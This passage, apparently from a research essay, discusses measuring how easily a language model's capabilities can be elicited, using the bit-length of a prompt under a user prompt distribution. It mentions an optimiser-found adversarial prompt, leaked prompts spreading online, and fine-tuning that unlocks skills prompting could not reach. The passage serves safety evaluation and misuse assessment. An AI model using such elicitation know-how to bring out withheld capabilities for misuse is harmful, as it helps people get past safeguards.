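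The measure works less well for people who use an optimiser. Hardly anyone would type "urgesTOBE quote!" by hand, so the measure would give this prompt an enormous length. But a program found it without an enormous search, so $2^b$ greatly overestimates the search needed. We could use a different $D$ for people with optimisers, but we would have to know what their software tends to find, which depends on the model being tested.

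The probabilities also change over time. Suppose a prompt starts at 30 bits and somebody posts it online. A week later a quarter of users copy it, so it takes 2 bits. By this measure, the skill has become about 270 million times easier to bring out, even though the weights haven't changed. The measure accurately describes what users can do, but it is a strange way to describe the model. A tester worried about misuse would have to treat any prompt that might become public as if it were already public.

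$D$ is also difficult to estimate. A log of ten million prompts gives a developer direct evidence about prompts with probabilities down to about $10^{-7}$, or 23 bits. A 40-bit prompt will almost certainly not appear in the log. A language model could estimate its probability from a description of the task, much as Madras and colleagues did for their hate-speech prompts, but the estimate would depend on which model we choose.

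Yes-or-no questions remain a problem. The prompts "say yes" and "say no" are both easy to think of, so the correct one takes few bits and the user will try it within a few attempts. But the guarantee of success within $2^b$ tries holds only if the user can recognise the right answer, and a user who could do that wouldn't need to ask the model.

The measure also covers only people who are limited to prompting. On Hofstätter and colleagues' coding task, prompting couldn't unlock the new models, so the number of tries would have been very high, but fine-tuning brought out the skill. People who can download the weights can fine-tune the model, so their effort should be estimated separately, in training examples and computing time.
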